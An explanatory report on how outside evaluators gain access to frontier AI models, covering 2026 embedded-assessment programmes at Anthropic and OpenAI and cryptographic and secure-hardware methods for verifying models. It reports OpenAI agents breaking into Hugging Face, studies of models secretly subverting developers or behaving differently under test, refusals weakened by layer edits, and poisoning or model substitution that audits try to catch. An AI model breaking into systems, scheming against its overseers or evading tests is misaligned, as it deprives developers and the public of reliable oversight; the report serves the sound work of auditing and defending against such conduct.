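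That warning applies to some of the terms that Hurel and colleagues propose. Evaluators would have to tell the developer about certain dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours, which gives the developer time to fix a problem before others can exploit it. But if the developer does nothing and the contract forbids the evaluator to tell anyone else, the public may never find out. Hurel and colleagues also propose legal protection for good-faith research, which would help only if it covered disclosure to people other than the developer.

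They also assign responsibility for each control. Evaluators share responsibility for every contractual measure and most procedures, such as training staff and reviewing session logs, but the developer alone is responsible for all the technical controls. This makes sense for preventing theft, since the developer owns the machines, but it leaves the auditor little power to check the equipment.

### Releasing part of a model

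Some developers want to learn about a model's risks before they publish it. In their paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues recommend opening access in stages, for example by starting with a small group of testers. A developer could also offer fine-tuning as a service before publishing the weights, without screening the training examples, to see what people try to do. This would probably reveal careless and casual misuse better than serious plots, because a patient attacker can wait for the weights.

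A developer can also split a model between the user's device and its own server. The user's device runs some of the layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, which runs the layers withheld from the user and sends activations back. The user can't run the whole model alone, so the developer can still cut off access.

However, the user sees the hidden part's inputs and outputs, which are what someone needs to reconstruct it or train a replacement. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions. Researchers don't yet know how the difficulty of reconstruction changes with the model's size, the share that is hidden, or where the model is split.

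Split models are also slow. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires at least one exchange with the server. If an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes an extra 50 seconds.

Withholding part of a model might not protect its refusals, even if that part stays well hidden. Kuo and colleagues weakened refusals by editing a single layer, and a user who holds several layers could try the same on those layers. Splitting a model may therefore be more useful for revoking access than for preserving its safeguards.

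Casper and colleagues also consider locking a model to approved hardware and releasing it in encrypted form. In practice, current methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and even small language models have hundreds of millions or more.

Shevlane discussed protections for models that run entirely on users' machines. One added weights that left the model's outputs unchanged but ruined its performance if anyone altered them, much as SpecDef does. Shevlane expected such protection to be hard to achieve, and the later attacks on tamper-resistant models support that view.

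### When the developer controls the interface

A developer that runs the interface could connect auditors to a better-behaved version of the model, refuse tests that might expose problems, or choose only friendly auditors. It could also use the logs to train the model to pass the auditors' tests. These proposals cite no published case of this, but an audit is supposed to provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's good faith.

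Someone other than the developer could decide who gets access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated programme for researchers. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that developers could let a neutral third party decide which uses to permit. Bucknall and Trager propose a board independent of the company's own research, or an outside organisation acting as an intermediary. Any of these could stop a developer from excluding its critics, but the developer would still run the tests.

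Shevlane suggested a central hub that would host many developers' models and control access to them, so developers would no longer control the interface. But the hub would need the weights, and a single collection of leading models would be very attractive to thieves. A break-in would also do more damage than one at a single developer, so the hub would need better security than any one developer has.

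Governments could also require a minimum level of access, as Shevlane proposed for outside researchers who study models' internals. Casper and colleagues think that without such a requirement, developers have strong incentives to restrict auditors. Shevlane also sees public rules as the answer to the complaint that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. Publishing a model lets people use it freely but gives them no say in how others use it, whereas a regulator could give the public some influence over both their own use and other people's.

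*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests examine the actual system. This is true only if the auditor is connected to the same system as everyone else. Auditors could check this themselves by opening ordinary customer accounts, without revealing who owns them, and sending the same prompts through those accounts and the research interface. If the research version refused 95% of 1,000 harmful requests and the public version refused 90%, the difference would be too large to put down to chance.

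The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as a recent update. Mozilla, like Bucknall and Trager, asks for stable versions, and it also asks for accurate labels. These would make such an explanation easier to check. But the comparison covers only outputs, so it can't show that the activations or fine-tuning results came from the model that customers use.

Tlaie and Farrell propose checking the model's digital fingerprint before an evaluation. This shows whether the file has changed since an earlier check, provided the auditor can see the fingerprint calculated from the real file. It doesn't show that the developer uses that file to serve customers, or that the reported results came from it. An auditor on the premises could watch some of these steps. A remote auditor would need proof from cryptography or secure hardware, or would have to trust the developer.

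## What access did outside evaluators get in 2026?

Outside evaluators got more access to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 than in earlier years, but the companies still decided what evaluators could examine and how much of the evidence they could publish. Both chief executives had promised evaluators access like that of employees. The terms announced so far mostly cover reading records, talking to staff and querying unreleased models. Only OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, an interpretability company, explicitly provides for studying a model's internals.

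An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. More often, evaluators have tested a nearly finished model through an interface. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) expect on-site work to be more secure than a remote connection, though on-site evaluators may see more trade secrets, sometimes by accident. The paper suggests supervising evaluators in the ways already described for visiting auditors and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts.

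### Early visits

METR, the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

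In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or get the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### The September pledges

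In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge, and the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI expressed support.

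"Employee-like" is a vague standard because companies don't give all their employees the same access. If a developer restricts access to its weights, as RAND advises, an evaluator with a typical employee's permissions might not have access to them.

More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders asked for more definite terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk to relevant staff one on one. Evaluators would control their own reports and have no other significant business with the company. The company could redact material only temporarily and for narrow reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.

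### Apollo's case for testing during development

Apollo Research studies *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

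A test just before release can't prevent a break-in that has already happened. But embedded evaluators might not have prevented it either, since they would have had to examine the right system, recognize the danger and persuade OpenAI to act.

Apollo acknowledged in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposed organising the work around specific safety claims by the developer, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control:

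1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, found no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion when the company used it internally.
4. The company would detect any reasoning that led to subversion.

Only the second resembles an ordinary model test. An evaluator needs the training tasks and their scoring rules to check whether training rewarded subversion, and logs of internal use to check for past attempts.

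Even with those records, an evaluator might not learn much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make results useful. Suppose a company has a million logs of internal use, and an evaluator reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds no attempted subversion. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or about 1,000 attempts in the full set. The evaluator might also have missed attempts in the logs they read. Besides knowing that the evaluator had access, readers therefore need to know how the evaluator chose the logs and how reliably the method catches known cases.

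Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of Anthropic's programme that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The company also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the private information and publish their conclusions and supporting evidence.

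Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes reported that the company could require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

On 5 November, METR published two reports from an eleven-week assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment did not cover whether the models' value safeguards worked. It began on 12 August, so most of the work took place before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

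The evaluators reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. This does not establish whether the team Anthropic announced in October can examine weights or activations.

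METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the data. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster.

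METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR itself remained uncertain even with access, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

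The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that the evaluators could publicly disagree with Anthropic. They agreed that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges had argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The November reports are evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but the complaint about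 authority still stands, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 22 September, OpenAI published its own plans for outside assessors to examine its *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that assessors would check the evidence, whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also have grey-box access to test whether safeguards withstood attempts to talk a model out of them. OpenAI would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

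In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors would receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lists source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

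| Assessor | Assignment | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
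| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Outputs from the run's checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |

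These descriptions don't establish whether Apollo, METR or Transluce can read a model's weights or activations as well as query it. None of the four assignments, as described, tests whether refusals survive fine-tuning. The first phase is therefore more likely to show how models behave during development than how well their safeguards would work if someone stole the models.

Goodfire's assignment also differs from an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Goodfire will publish some of the findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

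The assessors work on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI provides the devices. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

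Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six worked full time, that would be about 100 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's assessment at Anthropic and three for METR's first visit in March. Apollo plans to publish two reports. Transluce was due to start in early December and finish in January, so its findings could not yet be public.

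### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can report it. If those records are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from inaccurate rumors, but it also gives the company considerable control over whether Apollo can publish facts known mainly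 from people's memories.

Transluce controls its own report, subject to similar redactions, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. This undercuts one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, which was to examine models before release. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on problems in internal-only models, but the public won't know whether there were any.

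### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems nobody had thought to mention.

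OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes it hard for an employee to warn Apollo about a problem in private.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

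The arrangement meets only some of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. OpenAI chose several organisations with different expertise, and Transluce has editorial control, takes no payment and can report to the board's committee. But the access is much less than a senior employee doing similar work would have, and the restrictions on private conversations and on results from internal models directly conflict with the conditions.

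Mowshowitz considers the programme valuable but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly does. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so access may still improve.

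### Three dismissals

About six weeks before announcing these agreements, OpenAI dismissed safety team members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

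Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

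OpenAI defended the dismissals, citing "a thorough investigation" in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not link them to METR in its reply to Forlini. The company has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't determine whose account is right.

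The case could affect future audits whoever is right. Evaluators depend on employees to explain records and point out what is missing, and employees who don't know what they are allowed to say may decide it is safest to say nothing. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, but it also restricted Apollo's conversations with staff, which fits the researchers' fear of reduced access. No public evidence shows that the dismissals led to those restrictions.

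### What the law requires

Most of this access is voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, applies to companies that sign it. Its safety chapter requires them to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues explain. That requirement doesn't extend to letting the evaluators work inside the company.

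Illinois' SB 315, from 2026, would require large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's requirements for that framework. Charnock and colleagues list it among regulatory requirements rather than proposals. An auditor could check compliance using documents and interviews, without examining a model's weights.

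The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would also set up evaluations of advanced models, but neither is law.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to that model than the voluntary arrangements do, because evaluators would answer to the government instead of working under terms negotiated with the company. Charnock and colleagues propose a more limited role for government in the meantime, in which evaluators could take a serious concern to a public body if the company's oversight failed to address it.

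## Can cryptography and secure hardware verify a model without revealing it?

Cryptography and secure hardware can verify some claims about a model without revealing its weights. Secure hardware can show that a test score belongs to a particular model, and either method can show that an answer came from that model. The largest model researchers have produced such proofs for has about 400 billion parameters, and each proof took far more computing than generating the answer. Nobody appears to have produced a proof covering a leading model's whole training run.

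Someone checking a model might want evidence for three different claims:

- A reported test score came from this model.
- This model produced the answer a customer just received.
- The developer trained this model in the way it describes.

Evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to the others. A developer could honestly test one model and then serve a cheaper or altered one, and neither a secure room nor a research interface would reveal the switch. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) call this the "deployment integrity gap" in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*.

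### Fixing the weights without showing them

The developer first has to specify the model, which it can do with a *commitment* that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The simplest kind is a hash, the digital fingerprint that people already use to check downloaded models. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string, often 64 characters long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, so once the developer publishes the string, it can't pass off another model as the original to anyone who checks that model's string against the published one.

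Nobody can calculate the weights from the string, but anyone who already has a file can test whether it produces the same string. This could expose a company that was secretly serving someone else's open-weight model. A company can prevent such comparisons by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

A more elaborate commitment lets the developer prove facts about one part of a model. The developer cuts the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. To show that a piece belongs to the committed model, the developer reveals the piece and one other hash from each level. For a model cut into a million pieces, the developer needs to reveal only 20 hashes.

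A commitment proves very little by itself, since a developer can commit to a model it never uses. Someone still has to show that the committed weights are the ones that were tested, that produced a given answer, or that came from a given training run.

### Testing a model inside a protected processor

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's operator. It can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement that identifies the software and data it ran. The signature depends on a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for such a statement: that the signature is genuine, that the software is an approved version, and that the statement includes a fresh random number from the person checking,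 which stops the operator from reusing an old statement.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this hardware to run safety tests for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The procedure works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of test questions.
2. The protected area starts up with public software and creates an encryption key. It signs a statement linking the key to that software, so others know that only this software can decrypt what they send.
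3. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other sent.
4. The protected area decrypts and hashes both, then runs the test. It isolates the test program and the model so that neither can interfere with the hashes.
5. It signs a statement that binds the model, the test and the final score together, and publishes the statement in a public log.
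6. Later, another protected area loads the model to serve customers. It compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. With each answer, the customer receives a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

The first five steps show that the score came from this model, and the sixth shows that the same model is now answering. The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them.

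The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU (the chip that normally runs language models). Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarizing and toxic conversation. They also ran the tests without protection on an ordinary processor and on a GPU, which ran a less compressed version of the model.

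| | Protected area | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the paper's own prices, the protected area cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and the figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is the ratio for the ordinary processor.

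Most of this cost came from working without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference. They noted in 2025 that protected GPUs could not work together, which ruled out models too large for one GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that ease this limit by also encrypting the links between GPUs, so that the protected area can span several of them.

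If a model is too big for the hardware's protected area, the developer can have the hardware compress it and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The developer can then test the small version and serve the large one to users. The statement is accurate about where the small version came from, but the two versions may behave differently, so an auditor who cares about refusals would want to test both.

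Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. In the prototype, that was Amazon, which also ran the machines. Physical attacks have extracted the signing keys from such processors, which voids the guarantee, and *πCreds* (2026) notes that manufacturers don't promise protection against these attacks. Repeating an audit on several makers' hardware would make a result harder to fake, but it would also give a thief more places to steal the weights.

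### Proofs that need no special hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. For a language model, the public part is the prompt *x*, the answer *y* and the commitment. The developer proves that it knows weights *w* that match the commitment and satisfy

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *C* is the model's calculation, written out as additions and multiplications.

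A checker can verify such a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Doing the multiplication takes about a trillion steps. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers *r*, calculate *B* × *r*, multiply the result by *A*, and compare it with *C* × *r*, which takes about 300 million steps. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number *p*, a false claim passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*, and *p* can be in the billions.

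The checker sees the matrices in this example. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar random checks with commitments and random masking, so the checker learns only that the equation holds. For parts of a model that are not simple additions and multiplications, such as the functions between its layers, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

Scaramuzza and colleagues measured how long it takes to make and check such proofs for small models on a desktop computer. For a simple statistical model with 110 parameters, making a proof took 0.61 seconds and checking it took 0.16. Running the model took about five millionths of a second, so making the proof took roughly 100,000 times as long. For a small neural network with 7,800 parameters, the times were 0.74 and 0.15 seconds. Proofs for five image classifiers, with 0.4 million to 3.5 million parameters, took about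 7.8 seconds each because the software had padded all five calculations to the same size.

They consider full proofs best suited to an auditor who wants to examine one decision, perhaps months later, without relying on a hardware maker. They recommend sampling or secure hardware for a busy service.

### The largest models so far

Specialized systems have made proofs practical for much larger models.

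| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also reports that checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. The other two systems, Anthropic's FlashProve and a rival, appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't currently tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money or an attacker has tampered with the answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the rival system and compares it with FlashProve.

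The table makes FlashProve look faster than it would be on a full-sized dense model, because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Proofs are also still slow and expensive. Solberg's take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they verify and cost about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system to process the same text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95.

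The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only that one token was the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply under a looser rule, but it can't show whether someone cut the reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices used to generate it and the decision to stop. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that roughly 20,000 proofs would disclose a closed model entirely, so for now Sable is suited to open-weight models.

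Proof systems also generally work with whole numbers, whereas companies run models with rounded decimals, and converting a model changes its behaviour slightly. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Conversion had little effect on general ability in the two Qwen3 models that Solberg tested, whose MMLU scores fell by 1.6 points or less. But a different token at the start of an answer could turn a refusal into compliance, so a proof about the converted model is weak evidence of what the original would refuse.

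Solberg's solution is to serve the whole-number model itself. It ran slightly faster than a common 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, but generated text at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32 at once.

Song instead checks a random sample of the calculations that the company's ordinary software performed for each answer, allowing for normal rounding error. By default, it accepts an answer if the wrong calculations make up less than half of the computing work. It aims to catch companies that save money by running something cheaper. Someone could change a few words of an answer to serve a hidden purpose and still pass. A stricter limit of 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computing work for each proof.

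### Catching a substituted model

Outsiders can sometimes detect a substituted model from its answers alone. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the official weights. The paper proposes a simple test that asks a model for a "random" number many times, because each model consistently gives some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models.

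A mismatch doesn't prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that companies choose their own sampling settings and standing instructions, usually without documenting them, and that these choices can make the same model look like a different one in a simple comparison. It also identifies the hardest case, in which a company sends only a small share of requests to a substitute model. These tests work best for open-weight models, because testers can run the official version for comparison, whereas outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model.

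Spot checks with proofs avoid that problem. Suppose a company answers a million requests a day and secretly sends 1% of them to a cheaper model. An auditor picks 300 answers at random and asks for a proof that each came from the right model. The company can't produce a valid proof for an answer that came from the cheaper model. The chance that all 300 came from the right model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor catches at least one substitution about 95% of the time.

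Suppose also that a proof takes 80 times as much computing as an answer. Proving every answer would multiply the company's computing by 81, but proving 300 would add only 2.4%. The number of checks needed depends on the share of bad answers, and hardly at all on the total:

| Share of answers from the substitute | Random checks | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
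| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| One in a million | 3,000 | 0.3% |

The company must commit to its answers and the calculations behind them before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. Otherwise it could behave well only when someone is checking. Each check must also be reliable. If half the substituted answers passed anyway, 300 checks would catch a substitution only 78% of the time in the first case.

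*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that audits a small fraction of requests in this way. The system can detect model substitution, excessive compression and inflated bills, and it reduced the service's throughput by less than 1%.

Other systems check only a sample of the calculation behind a single answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided Llama-2-70B's work on a very short text into 163 chunks, committed to the values at every boundary, and proved that five of the chunks were computed correctly. The proofs took about 21 minutes to make and 46 seconds to check, and checking them didn't require the weights. Only three of the five chunks were chosen at random, so a single faulty chunk outside the other two would have been missed about 98% of the time. Proofs made with the method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* take only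 12 milliseconds to check, but each one reveals some of the weights.

Spot checks are better at catching cheap substitutes than targeted sabotage. A company that substitutes a cheaper model has to do it often to save much money. If an intruder replaces the model for everyone, the first check will expose the change. But an intruder who diverts only one organisation's requests to an altered model might affect one answer in a million, and random checks would almost certainly miss it. The people most likely to be targeted would need a way to demand proofs of their own answers.

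### Checking how a developer trained a model

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies spot checks to fine-tuning. Its system, AFTUNE, is for a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a closed model on the customer's data. The customer can't see the weights and wants to know whether the company did all the training and added nothing of its own.

AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The company saves the model's state at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes of what it saved. After training, the customer chooses some blocks. A trusted execution environment on the company's machines recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the saved ones. The environment never has to hold the entire model, and training runs on ordinary GPUs.

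Recording the evidence lengthened training by 11% to 28% for Qwen3-14B and by 18% to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. With medium-sized blocks, the records for 2,048 training examples took up 146 gigabytes for the Llama model. Checking one block took 48 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for the whole training run, so customers will rarely want to check everything one block at a time, but they can check several blocks at once on separate machines.

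How well a sample works depends on how many blocks the tampering touches. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the company does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10% of the blocks that take in examples | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters in one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

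AFTUNE is good at catching a company that skimps on the work. A small, deliberate change to the weights is much harder to catch because it may affect only one block. Someone planting a hidden behaviour would make roughly this kind of change, so a customer worried about that would have to check every block. AFTUNE can also check answers, but Jin and colleagues recommend more precise arithmetic for this because coarse rounding could hide tampering.

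An auditor could use the same approach to check a developer's safety training. The developer would commit to its training examples, and the checks would show whether it had used them as described. But the auditor would still have to read the examples, because training on poisoned data exactly as described would pass every check. AFTUNE also takes the starting model as given, so it would miss anything someone planted during pre-training.

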